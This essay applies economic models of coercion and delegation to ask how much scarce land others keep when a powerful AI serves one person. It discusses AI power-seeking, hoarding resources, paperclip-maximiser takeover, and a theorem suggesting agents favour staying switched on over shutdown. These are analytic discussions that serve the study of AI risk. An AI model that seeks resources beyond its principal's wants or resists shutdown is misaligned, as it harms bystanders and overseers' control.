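# What Happens to Everyone Else When a Powerful AI Serves One Person's Preferences

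## The question and the argument for crowding out

An AI system that acts for one person can affect everyone else who wants the same things. Suppose the system is better than any human or rival machine at finding, bargaining for, buying or seizing goods. If those goods are limited, other people may end up with less. Whether this would happen, under what conditions, and how much others would lose are partly questions about AI, but economists have long studied the underlying situation with models of force, trade and delegation.

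In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use the economic terms for delegation, in which a principal charges an agent with fulfilling her goals. Here the principal is a person and the agent is an AI. Korinek and Balwit add that an agent needs some freedom in how it acts, because otherwise the principal gets no benefit from its greater ability or better knowledge. Traditional theory tends to play this down. A principal who grants that freedom need not know how the AI gets results, so the AI can cause losses to other people that the principal never decided to impose.

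### Ada, Ben and Cal

Ada, Ben and Cal share 90 hectares of land, with 30 hectares each. The land is all equally good, all of it is in use, and nobody can make more. Ada then acquires a powerful AI that acts for her, while Ben and Cal have nothing like it. How many hectares does each of them hold afterwards?

Land suits the purpose because it is both scarce and rival. A good is scarce when there is less of it than people would use if it cost nothing. It is rival when one person's use of it keeps others from using it. The formula for a vaccine is not rival, since Ada's laboratory and Ben's can use it at the same time. Outdoor air is rival in the strict sense, but it is not scarce, because there is enough for everyone. When all 90 hectares of land are in use and Ada holds *a* of them, Ben and Cal have the other 90 − *a* between them.

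AI might make many scarce things plentiful. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, allows for a "superabundant world" as one possible result. The question would then no longer arise for many products, but it would remain for land and anything else that we cannot produce more of.

Dominance means the ability to get first choice of the available goods. Ada could have it by force, or by being rich enough to outbid everyone. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model an economy in which the strong take from the weak, and in one of their examples wealth replaces strength. A chief who wants only gold owns all the houses, and a group of merchants who have gold want only houses. The merchant with the most gold gets first pick, just as the strongest man would if houses were taken by force. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a later book chapter with the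 same title, also mention softer forms of power such as rank, seniority, rhetoric and charm. An AI that argued well enough on Ada's behalf might get her first choice without threatening anyone.

Crowding out occurs when other people end up with less of a good, or in a lower place, than they would have without the AI. In the example, each person would have had 30 hectares without it, so if Ben ends up with 22, the AI has crowded him out of 8. The extreme case is total exclusion, in which Ben and Cal have no land. Dominance can exist without any crowding out, because Ada may be able to get every field in the district but have no use for another one.

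Crowding out also concerns one good at a time, which leaves open whether a person is worse off overall. If the AI buys part of Ben's farm at a price he is glad to accept, he has less land but more money. If it seizes the same fields, he loses them without compensation. Ben is crowded out from land in both cases, though few people would regard them as equally bad.

### The paperclip maker and the faithful servant

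Much thinking about powerful AI and limited resources starts with a machine whose goal nobody shares. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. The machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories because it can use everything to make paperclips, not out of malice.

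In a less famous part of the same paper, Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve "some particular human" and which has no desire to revolt. He also warned that developers might build a system to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Such a system would work as its builders intended, unlike the one in the paperclip story, which results from a mistake by well-meaning programmers.

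Bostrom proposed that all humans should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He thought the exact division mattered less, because if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. On that view, some crowding out is tolerable as long as no one is excluded entirely. But this reasoning depends on the benefits being vast, and 90 hectares of land is a fixed amount.

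The difference between a paperclip maker and an AI that serves only Ada is enormous for Ada but smaller than it looks for Ben and Cal. The paperclip maker gives their welfare no weight, and Ada's AI gives it weight only so far as she cares about them. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economics and AI research share a model of a rational agent, which picks the option *L* with the highest expected utility, E[U(*L*)]. In its basic form, the model counts only consequences for the chooser. A loss to a bystander enters only if someone adds it as a cost *C*(*L*), so that the agent maximises E[U(*L*) − *C*(*L*)] instead. An AI that maximises only Ada's utility has no such term for losses to Ben.

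Economists could borrow the paperclip logic because of this common structure. In the model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018), the AI's payoff is a function of the resources it holds and does not refer to paperclips, so the algebra stays the same if Ada's satisfaction replaces paperclip output. Gans's article for general readers, *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), moves closer to the human case. It concludes that the greater risk may be an "old-fashioned" one, in which a human creates an AI with the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds. Ada's case is more ordinary still, because she wants land and is interested in power only as a way of getting it.

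The distinction affects which remedies would work. Alignment, in the narrow technical sense, means getting an AI to try to do what its designers or users want. That would fix the paperclip maker, but it would not help Ben and may even be what harms him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that people can carry out deliberate plans with a very capable AI only if it reliably follows their goals, so progress against takeover by machines can raise the risk of misuse by people. They have in mind catastrophes such as a totalitarian dictatorship, whereas the land example requires no malice, only someone who would like a bigger farm. Carvalho holds that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks, and a dispute over farmland is easy to overlook beside those fears.

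However, one person having the powerful AI does not by itself mean that everyone else loses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers cases of concentrated power in which the technology behaves as its operators intend, but argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correctives fail. Smaller harms, such as Ben and Cal's loss, need the same kind of explanation. The explanation for their loss has several parts, any of which could be false.

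### Four premises

The argument for crowding out, in its strongest form, runs as follows:

1. The AI makes its principal stronger or richer than everyone else.
2. The principal's wants do not run out before the supply does.
3. Nothing makes it worthwhile to leave others a share.
4. The AI uses what it wins for its principal.

If all four premises hold, Ada gets all 90 hectares and Ben and Cal get none. Such total exclusion takes strong premises. Weaker versions might still support a prediction of some crowding out, so refuting one of the four does not show that Ben and Cal are safe.

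Premises 1 and 2 come almost directly from Gans, who reduces the paperclip argument to two claims, that the AI can take resources at will and that it has a use for all of them. In his model, the AI is stronger than every human, and the marginal value of resources is still above zero when the AI holds the entire supply. For Ada, this means the ninetieth hectare must still be worth something to her.

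Premise 1 requires only that Ada's AI be able to beat whatever Ben and Cal can muster, so it does not have to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Such an advantage is easy to imagine in a world of three people. In the real world, "everyone else" includes governments, large companies and other people with their own AIs, so the premise becomes a strong claim about how far ahead one person can get.

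A human principal differs most from a paperclip maximiser over premise 2. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for a general reason to expect a capable AI to gather resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as the idea that certain things, such as resources, help with a very wide range of further goals. So whatever Ada wants, her AI probably has some reason to get more resources, but that is far from a reason to get all of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. A paperclip maximiser has an open-ended goal by construction, but Ada may not have one.

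Premise 3 concerns whether Ada would leave some land to her neighbours even if she could use every hectare. One reason she might is that she cares about them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the picture of an agent that pursues a single goal at the expense of all others. Someone who has many uses for more money can still pass it up out of regard for other people's welfare, for fairness or for the law. If Ada is like that, and her AI serves all her preferences, not just her liking for land, premise 3 fails.

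A powerful party might also benefit from restraint, even without kindness. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants most of what pessimists assume, namely that the AI is acquisitive, is stronger than humans, and puts zero weight on their welfare. He argues from the AI's incentives that the very worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. His AI wants zinc for paperclips and serves no one, but his reasoning applies to Ada, at least in outline, because it depends on what a strong party gains by holding back, whoever enjoys the gains. How well it applies depends on the good, since Thompson's humans produce things that the AI wants, whereas Ben and Cal did not produce their land.

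The research behind this argument is limited. Thompson remarks that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, that most of them assume a misaligned system would cause harm, and that Gans is the rare exception who examines the system's own incentives. The most relevant work on premises 1 to 3 is therefore a handful of theoretical models, most of them about an AI with no human principal.

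Premise 4 instead addresses the risk that Ada's AI wins the land and then uses it for something she never asked for. Gans calls the risk of losing one's resources to a stronger agent that one has switched on, and whose interests differ from one's own, the "control problem". If Ada avoids it, she has what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, a match between the system's goals and its operator's. Social alignment, in their terms, also takes into account the effects on everyone else.

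Premise 4 matters much less for Ben and Cal, because whether they lose their land depends on premises 1 to 3. Their 60 hectares are gone whether Ada plants wheat on them or the AI covers them with machinery for some purpose of its own. Premise 4 determines who gains. If the AI does not serve Ada, however, premises 2 and 3 have to be true of the AI's goal instead of hers, because what matters then is whether there is enough land to satisfy that goal. Her own 30 hectares are then at risk too. In the case of the paperclip maker, the first three premises hold and the fourth fails, so the person who switched the machine on loses her land along with her neighbours.

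## When the strong can take from the weak

Under premise 1, the AI makes Ada stronger or richer than everyone else. A simple way to find out what would follow is to assume an extreme case, in which Ada can take whatever she likes from Ben and Cal and they can't stop her. Piccione and Rubinstein designed their jungle model for such a world. They kept it as close as they could to the textbook model of a market, which economists call an exchange economy. The only difference is that people in an exchange economy start with possessions and trade them at prices, whereas people in the jungle start with a rank and take what they want from anyone below them.

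In separate comments at the end of the article, Piccione presents it as a theoretical study of coercion, while Rubinstein also sees it as a rhetorical exercise. He asks lecture audiences to imagine their first economics class at the "University of the Jungle", so that they notice how much an ordinary course takes for granted. Neither economist claims to describe a real society. The theorems therefore show what would follow if an AI gave Ada this kind of power, but they don't show whether an AI could do so.

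### How the model works

Four things define a jungle:

- There are *K* kinds of goods, in fixed total amounts *w* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ). A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each kind.
- Each person has preferences over bundles. More of any good is better, and tiny changes in a bundle never cause a sudden jump in how much someone likes it.
- Each person has a consumption set, which contains every bundle that person is able to consume. The set has an upper bound. Anyone who can consume two bundles can also consume any mixture of them, and anyone who can consume a bundle can consume a smaller one.
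- A single ranking orders everyone by strength, with no ties, and everybody knows it. A person can take anything that a lower-ranked person has.

The results depend heavily on the upper bound, because without it the strongest person would take everything. In the land example, there is one good and *w* is 90 hectares. If each person can use at most 50 hectares, each consumption set runs from 0 to 50.

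An allocation lists each person *i*'s holdings, *z*ᵢ, and a pile of goods that nobody holds, *z*₀. It is a jungle equilibrium if nobody can get a bundle they prefer by taking goods from either the unclaimed pile or one weaker person. Formally, there is no pair of people, *i* stronger than *j*, and no bundle *y* that *i* can consume and prefers to *z*ᵢ, with *y* ≤ *z*ᵢ + *z*₀ or *y* ≤ *z*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ. The inequalities allow the taker to throw some goods away.

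Suppose that before the AI arrives, Ben is the strongest, Cal is second and Ada is the weakest. A division of land is an equilibrium if nobody who wants more is able to get it. With a limit of 50 hectares each, an equal split of 30 hectares is not an equilibrium, because Ben wants 20 more and can take them from either neighbour. But 50 for Ben, 40 for Cal and none for Ada is an equilibrium, even though Cal and Ada are unhappy with it. Cal wants another 10 hectares, but all the other land belongs to Ben, who is stronger. Ada wants 50, but both Ben and Cal are stronger than she is.

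### Choosing in order of strength

Letting people choose in order of strength always produces such an allocation, so every jungle has at least one. The strongest person picks their favourite bundle from the whole stock *w*, then the next strongest picks from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Each person has a favourite because a continuous preference has a best point on a closed and bounded set. The result is an equilibrium because anything a person could now take from the pile or from someone weaker was already available at their turn, and they chose something else.

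Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship. Richter and Rubinstein (2024) stress in *No Prices No Games!* that it is a way of finding the equilibrium, not the equilibrium concept, so the equilibrium doesn't require people to actually take turns in order of strength.

Their book also has a version that fits the land example almost exactly. People divide one pie, and each has a satiation point, or peak, which is the size of slice they like best. In equilibrium, people get their peaks in order of rank until what is left of the pie is too small for the next person's peak. That person gets what is left, and everyone further down gets nothing. If the peaks add up to no more than the pie, everyone gets their peak. With 90 hectares and peaks of 50, Ben gets 50 and Cal gets the remaining 40.

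Ada's AI now moves her from the bottom of the ranking to the top. She takes 50 hectares, Ben gets the remaining 40 and Cal gets none. Compared with the jungle without the AI, Ben has lost 10 hectares and Cal has lost all 40 of his. How much damage the AI does depends on how much land each person can use:

| Most that each can use (hectares) | Without the AI: Ben, Cal, Ada | With the AI: Ben, Cal, Ada |
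|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 40 | 40, 40, 10 | 40, 10, 40 |
| 50 | 50, 40, 0 | 40, 0, 50 |
| 90 | 90, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 90 |

If nobody can use more than 30 hectares, strength makes no difference because there is enough land for all three. At a limit of 40, Cal bears the entire loss, and Ben loses nothing even though Ada has overtaken him. At a limit of 90, the AI takes all of Ben's land, and Cal loses nothing because Cal had no land.

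Ben and Cal together are left with the total minus what Ada can use, whatever their own ranks are. Their ranks only determine how they divide the remainder, and the weaker of the two runs short first. A forecast of how much an AI would take from "everyone else" could therefore be right about the total without showing that one person bears nearly all of the loss.

Richter and Rubinstein show, for a jungle in which people compete for houses, that moving up the ranking never hurts the person who moves. With a single good like land, only the people she overtakes can lose. Had the AI lifted Ada one place, to second, Ben would have kept his 50 hectares. A fourth neighbour who was already weaker than Ada would lose nothing, because the same people would still be ahead of him in a different order, and they would take the same total. (This need not hold with several goods, since a different order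 can change which goods run out.) The number of possible losers therefore depends on where the AI's owner starts. If Cal had acquired the AI instead of Ada and moved past Ben, Ben would have lost 10 hectares and Ada would still have had no land.

### Who held the land before

Ada, Ben and Cal originally had 30 hectares each. In the jungle without the AI, they would end up with different holdings unless 30 hectares is all each can use. How much the AI crowds anyone out therefore depends on whether the baseline is their original holdings or what they would hold in the jungle without the AI.

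In Piccione and Rubinstein's own model, all the goods begin in a common pile, so nobody starts with holdings of their own. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, let people begin with holdings and find that, under the original assumptions, this affects only whom the strong take from, not what everyone ends up with. Their earlier discussion paper of the same title (2014) describes the sequence. The strongest person collects what she wants from everyone else, then the next strongest collects from those still weaker, and so on.

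For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cal each have 30 hectares and can use 50, and the AI puts Ada first. If she takes 20 hectares from Cal, Ben then takes Cal's remaining 10. If she takes the 20 from Ben instead, he replaces them by taking all 30 of Cal's. Either way, Ada ends up with 50 hectares, Ben with 40 and Cal with none.

Ben ends up with 10 hectares more than he started with because the rules of the jungle let him rob Cal. He could have done that before Ada had an AI, so the AI is not the reason for his gain. It might be more realistic to suppose that the law used to protect all three, and that the AI puts only Ada beyond its reach. Ben and Cal still could not take from each other, and they would share 40 hectares in whatever proportion Ada left them. Together they would lose 20 hectares, compared with the 50 they lose when Ada gets the AI in a jungle. The model does not cover this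 mixed case, because it applies one ranking to everybody. But Ben and Cal have 40 hectares between them in both the mixed case and the jungle with the AI, so that figure is safer to apply to real cases than the size of their loss.

### Can there be more than one equilibrium?

The definition allows a jungle to have several equilibria, because a person may take from only one weaker person at a time. In a jungle with several equilibria, knowing who is strongest would not be enough to predict what others have left.

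Richter and Rubinstein give an example with three people and one unit each of three goods. Nobody can hold more than one unit in total, and everyone's utility is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where the *x*'s are the quantities of the three goods. Suppose each person holds the full unit of a different good, which gives each a utility of 1. The strongest person gains nothing by swapping some of her good for one other person's, because the last term is zero unless she holds all three goods. A third of a unit of each good would give her 1 + 1/27, but she would have to take from both of the others to get it. So this allocation counts as an equilibrium even though the strongest person could do better.

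Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such cases by assuming that the jungle is "smooth", which roughly means that people's tastes and limits have no kinks and that everyone strictly prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one alone. The equilibrium is then unique. If someone does not have the best bundle that the stronger people have left within reach, a small step towards it would make them better off. That step may change the quantities of many goods, but a short lemma shows that in a smooth jungle the person can also gain by adding a little of one good and giving up a little of another. They can take the added amount from a single weaker person or from the pile, so the allocation was not an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, therefore, everyone has the best of what the stronger people left, which is what choosing in order of strength produces.

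Houba and colleagues deal with the problem more directly, by letting a strong person take from several people at once. In their example, a strong person wants pairs of shoes, while one weaker person has a left shoe and another has a right shoe. A single shoe is useless to her, so under the original definition, which lets her take from only one person at a time, she takes neither. Under the new definition she takes both. They prove that the equilibria are then exactly the allocations that result from people choosing in order of strength, even when tastes have kinks. This version suits a powerful AI better, since it is hard to see what would confine the AI to one victim at a time. For a single good such as land, both definitions give the same answer.

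### Efficiency, and goods that nobody uses

A smooth jungle's equilibrium is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Under any other allocation, the strongest person whose bundle changes is worse off. Everyone stronger than her has the same goods as before, so her new bundle must come from the same remainder she chose from in equilibrium, and she already had her single favourite from that remainder.

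No mutually beneficial trades remain because the weak have nothing that the strong still want. A division can be efficient whether or not it is equal. With a limit of 50 hectares per person, 30 each would be just as efficient as 50, 40 and 0, since any extra hectare for one person has to come from another. Yet no ranking by strength produces the equal split. Three people can be ranked in only six ways, so rankings can produce at most six of the infinitely many efficient divisions.

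The efficiency result fails when the strongest person has more than one favourite. Houba and colleagues show this with two units of one good and one unit of another. The stronger person values the goods only in matched pairs, so the second unit of the plentiful good is worth nothing to her, though the weaker person would value it. She has no reason to give it up and he cannot take it, so she may keep all, some or none of it, and each outcome is an equilibrium. Whatever she keeps is wasted unless she chooses to give it to him.

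In another of their examples, the remedy is trade. There is one unit each of two goods, and the stronger person has room for one unit in total and does not care which good it is. The weaker person, whose utility is √*x*₁ + √*x*₂, would much rather have some of both. If the stronger person happens to take all of one good, he is left with all of the other and a utility of 1. Swapping half a unit of each good would raise his utility to about 1.41 and leave her just as well off. Houba and colleagues leave open whether a stronger person has any incentive to make such a gift or trade, and they describe the cases that need trade as unusual.

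The difference between what Ada can use and what she holds matters for her neighbours. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model nobody can hold more than they can consume, so a limit of 50 hectares guarantees that 40 remain. But if Ada could hold all 90 hectares, and everything beyond the fiftieth were worthless to her, an allocation in which her AI keeps all 90 would also be an equilibrium. Her limited wants make it possible for others to have land, but do not ensure that they get any. An AI that hoarded spare land "just in case" could exclude Ben and Cal completely without benefiting Ada. A rule against holding land she cannot use would not make her worse off.

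### Production and occupations

Piccione and Rubinstein also sketch a jungle with production, which replaces the fixed stock *w* with the set of bundles the economy can produce. The strongest person chooses a bundle from this set, the next strongest chooses among the bundles that are still possible given that choice, and so on. The earlier results still hold if the economy can always produce more of one good by producing less of any one other good, as when all the goods depend on the same input.

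Piccione warns, however, that the outcome may not be efficient if the strong also decide how to produce things. There may be several ways to make everything the strongest person can consume, and he has no reason to pick the one that leaves the most for the next person. This seems a likely way for an AI to crowd people out. Suppose Ada wants only wheat, and her AI can grow all she could eat on either 50 hectares or, with more careful irrigation, 20. If Ada is indifferent between the two methods, nothing in the jungle makes the AI choose the one that spares 30 hectares for her neighbours.

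*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) goes further and lets people choose their occupations. An occupation determines what someone can produce and consume and how much they value each good. People choose before a lottery draws the order of strength, with every order equally likely. The strong can make the weak supply goods as well as hand over what they have, so the model allows for forced labour. From strongest to weakest, each person gets the highest payoff they can without changing the payoffs of anyone stronger, though the stronger people's exact bundles may change.

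This procedure again produces an equilibrium, which is efficient as long as money cannot change hands. The uniqueness argument does not apply here, partly because goods have to balance exactly. If a strong person gives something up to take something else, somebody must end up with what was given up. There may be other equilibria that are inefficient, and Carbajal and colleagues set these aside.

They then compare the jungle with a market that has the same people in the same occupations. The total of everyone's payoffs, measured in money, is at least as high in the market. To see why, suppose an extra hectare of land is worth 50 to someone who has none, and this value falls in a straight line to zero at the fiftieth hectare. If each of the three people has thirty hectares, the land is worth 1,050 to each of them and 3,150 in total. In the jungle with Ada on top, she gets land worth 1,250,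 Ben gets land worth 1,200, and Cal gets none, for a total of 2,450. Ada's last few hectares are worth almost nothing to her but would be worth a great deal to Cal. He would buy them in a market, but he cannot in the jungle because Ada can take whatever he might pay with.

The two totals are equal when everyone can have all they want at the same time, which Carbajal and colleagues call having plentiful resources. In the land example, this happens when each person can use only 30 hectares.

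The market's advantage is less certain once people have adjusted their occupations to the system they live in. The proof then requires that every occupation available in the jungle also exists in the market, and that no single person can shift prices by changing occupation. Someone with a uniquely capable AI might well be able to shift prices, so the result might not apply to Ada even if she never took anything by force.

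Carbajal and colleagues also work through an example with two identical people. In the equilibrium where both choose the same occupation, whoever turns out stronger takes one unit of each of two goods from the other and gets a payoff of 4, while the other gets 0, for an average of 2. Each would get 3 if they left each other alone, and each can get 3.5 in a market where they specialise and trade. Before they know who will be stronger, either of them would choose the market. But someone who already knew she would be the stronger one would prefer the jungle, where she gets 4 instead of 3.5. Ada is in that position as soon as she has her AI, so an argument that everyone gains from markets may not persuade her.

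### What the ranking leaves out

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their notion of power is crude. They do not explain where strength comes from, just as the textbook market model leaves out how people got their possessions. In their model, the strong lose nothing by using their strength, and people cannot combine their strength, so Ben and Cal cannot resist Ada together. Piccione and Rubinstein think the missing elements would be easy to add, although Piccione reports from preliminary work that coalitions are subtle.

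Richter and Rubinstein point out two more simplifications. The first is that strength has no cycles. But a fight might go to whoever is better at two out of three things, such as agility, speed and strength, and then A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. An AI that excels at persuasion but cannot guard a fence could easily end up in such a cycle. The second is that the stronger person always wins. A more realistic model might give the weaker one some chance.

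They also consider a jungle in which the ranking depends on which house people are fighting over. An equilibrium still exists, but there may be more than one. Something like this probably describes real AI systems better than a single ranking does. Ada's AI might outdo everyone at buying land in online auctions but be of little help in evicting a tenant, so who is strongest would depend on the good in dispute.

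### The condition for total exclusion

Gans adds an AI to the simple version, in which using power takes no resources, the origin of power is unexplained, and no one forms coalitions. He represents the human population as a continuous line, with strength *s* running from 0 for the weakest person to 1 for the strongest. Each person starts with some resources, and the AI starts with none. The AI's payoff is π(*x*; θ), where *x* is the amount of resources it holds and θ is its technology for using them. The payoff never falls as *x* grows. The economy's total resources, including any that nobody holds, are *X*. Following Houba and colleagues, Gans lets a strong party take from any number of weaker ones at once.

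His Proposition 1 formalizes the conditions behind premises 1 and 2: the AI's strength is greater than 1, and ∂π(*X*; θ)/∂*x* > 0, meaning its payoff is still rising when it holds the entire supply.

If both are true, there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the AI has everything. Gans omits the short proof as trivial. Since the AI's payoff never falls and is still rising at *X*, holding *X* is better for it than holding any smaller amount. If any human had something left, or if anything lay unclaimed, the AI would be better off taking it and could do so. Once it has everything, no human is strong enough to take anything back. Humans need not be helpless, and they can differ in strength by any amount, as long as the AI is stronger than all of them.

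Ada meets the condition on strength but not the one on wants, because her satisfaction stops rising at 50 of the 90 hectares. Gans remarks that if the AI's best quantity is less than *X*, humans may have fewer resources than before but some will remain. For Ben and Cal, that would be the other 40 hectares. But Gans assumes a payoff that never falls, so that land may not be left to them. If Ada's payoff levels off at 50 hectares, she is indifferent between 50 and 90, and Houba and colleagues found that strong people in this situation may keep goods they cannot use. Some land is certain to remain only if extra hectares are a nuisance to Ada, or if her AI gives up what is of no use to her.

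## How much the principal wants

Ben and Cal keep 40 of the 90 hectares only if Ada has no use for more than 50. Under premise 2, she has no such limit. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that the jungle equilibrium would be "uninteresting" without limits on consumption. Only those limits keep the strongest person from taking everything.

The paper defends its limits on how much people want by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, and that a model with limits is no less realistic than one without them. But it concedes that a limit on the desire for wealth isn't plausible. It suggests that people want great wealth to influence how society allocates things, to show off, or to gain status, and that it makes little sense to model those desires in the same way as basic needs. Its model therefore leaves such desires out, as standard market models do.

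The omission does no harm in a comparison of two theories that both make it, but it matters more for a forecast about Ada. A powerful AI could quickly satisfy her basic needs, leaving only the desires that the model omits. The jungle model covers how much land is left over if Ada wants to farm and eat, but not what happens if she wants a say in how the whole district is run.

Piccione and Rubinstein also mention that the limits could be read as the most a person can protect. Ada might then want all 90 hectares but be able to guard only 50. They warn that their efficiency result would no longer hold on this reading. The limit would also be much less reassuring, because a capable AI could presumably guard land better than Ada can. The AI that made premise 1 true would then help make premise 2 true.

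### Consumption, projects and means

Some of the land Ada wants is for her own consumption, such as fields to feed her household, a garden, and somewhere to ride. Even if she has expensive tastes, her body and her time limit these wants, because she can eat only so much and ride in only one place at a time.

She may also have projects, meaning aims whose success doesn't depend on what she can enjoy herself. If she wants to restore the district's ancient forest, 80 hectares of trees are better than 50, and 90 are better still. A project like this can use any amount of land, so it can crowd out Ben and Cal even if it isn't selfish.

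Finally, Ada may want land for security or influence. She could sell a few fields after a bad harvest, keep empty ground between herself and a quarrelsome neighbour, or own enough to get her way when the district decides where to build a road. How much land she wants for these purposes depends on what she fears and what she hopes to control, so it is hard to predict from how much she wants for bread and gardens.

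Premise 2 holds if Ada has even one want that never runs out. She could be completely satisfied with her dinners and her garden and still have a use for the ninetieth hectare because of the forest. In the jungle, taking that hectare has no downside for her, so even a trivial use is reason enough. If taking it would require money, cause her trouble or give her a bad conscience, the use has to at least make up for that. If she only slightly prefers more trees, she might then leave a good deal of land alone.

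### Why a modest goal can need large means

Wanting land as a means is the hardest of these to predict, because a modest final goal can lead to a large demand for resources. The reason is instrumental convergence. Carlsmith (2021) explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one.

Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even learned to lock up ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could have used the ramps to get in.

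The ramps suggest that Ada's AI would have a reason to take a field she never uses if Ben could use it to challenge her. Her satiation point for farmland would then be a poor guide to how much the AI takes. But in the game, one team's success was the other's failure, and neighbours usually have much less to fear from each other. Carlsmith also says it isn't clear how much planning these simple AIs were doing.

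One objection is that ambition is a human trait which machines need not share. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that humans got their urge to dominate from natural selection. Carlsmith replies that the case for expecting AIs to seek power rests on how useful power is, and doesn't assume that they resemble us. The objection is weaker still when the AI serves a person, because Ada is human and the AI can get its ambitions from her.

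Many people don't seem to seek much power. Carlsmith thinks this often reflects their circumstances. For most people, trying to found a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A powerful AI would make many things as easy to get as that cheque. Ada may be content with 30 hectares today because getting more would take years of work and lawsuits, so she might still want more if she only had to ask.

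*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses a different example, a bank that a decent person wouldn't rob even if sure of getting away with it. Robbing the bank would be easy money, like the cheque, but it would have a victim. If Ada's AI finds neighbours who are happy to sell, she is more like the person crossing the street, and we should expect her to accept much more land than she has now. If the AI has to drive Ben off his farm, her scruples may stop her.

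The same paper distinguishes three claims: that resources are useful for most goals, that most agents will pursue them, and that most agents will pursue them far enough to disempower everyone else. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but very few people seek permanent control over humanity, partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing. Premise 2 requires Ada to want the last hectare, even if she has no wish to rule the world, and she might not want it, however useful land is in general.

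### What the theorems can predict

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. The theorem compares moves across every possible way of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. If one move can lead to every pattern of future states that another can, and to more besides, it is the better move under at least as many shufflings as the other. Most shufflings therefore favour staying switched on over permanent shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

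The objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of 2 or less, it will shut itself down, no matter how many shufflings would have kept it running. The theorem is meant for cases where we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. But we know a fair amount about what people want. If Ada is satisfied with 50 hectares, it doesn't matter how many other possible Adas would have wanted 90.

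*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a weaker claim. It finds some truth in the idea that most goals favour more power, but proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second raises the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/12 chance of that disaster. An agent that would be happy with only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9.

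The kind of power people want therefore depends on how hard they are to please. If Ada only wants to avoid hunger, she has a reason to hold some reserves, and a full barn or good crop insurance might serve her as well as extra land. If only a perfect forest will satisfy her, she needs control over whatever the forest depends on.

Almost any agent would like absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and would like near-absolute power almost as much. But power will tempt an agent less if life without it is already very good, or if getting it takes a lot of effort or risk. Ada's life with 50 hectares may be very good, so she might not bother. But a strong enough AI would reduce the effort and risk, and she could accept more control simply because it was easy to get. The argument that agents will seek power because it is useful is therefore most worrying when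 one AI is far ahead of everyone. In a world with many powerful parties, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up a quiet life, the usefulness of power may be a poor predictor of whether agents will seek it.

Carlsmith points out that an agent with short-term goals has less reason to gather resources that become useful only later. *Superintelligence 12* adds that large investments are also less worthwhile when a goal takes few resources to achieve. If Ada asks for enough flour to last the week, an AI that cares only about this request has little reason to spend years acquiring farms. But Carlsmith expects people to want help with long-term aims as well, and security and influence are almost by nature long-term aims.

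### When technology creates new uses for land

Gans considers another limit, which is not knowing how to use a resource. Making paperclips today takes certain metals and equipment, and other resources don't help. For a given technology θ, the marginal value of resources to the AI therefore falls to zero before it holds the entire supply *X*. The condition for taking everything then fails, even though the AI always prefers more paperclips.

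But the AI can invest in better technology. In Gans's model, it uses an amount θ of its resources for research, which lets it extract *r*(θ) resources in total. More research never lowers this total, but each unit adds less than the one before. The AI has *r*(θ) − θ left for paperclips. It maximizes this amount by investing until *r*′(θ) = 1, when the last unit invested brings in one more unit of usable resources. If it can make the entire supply usable before that point, it invests only the minimum needed to do so.

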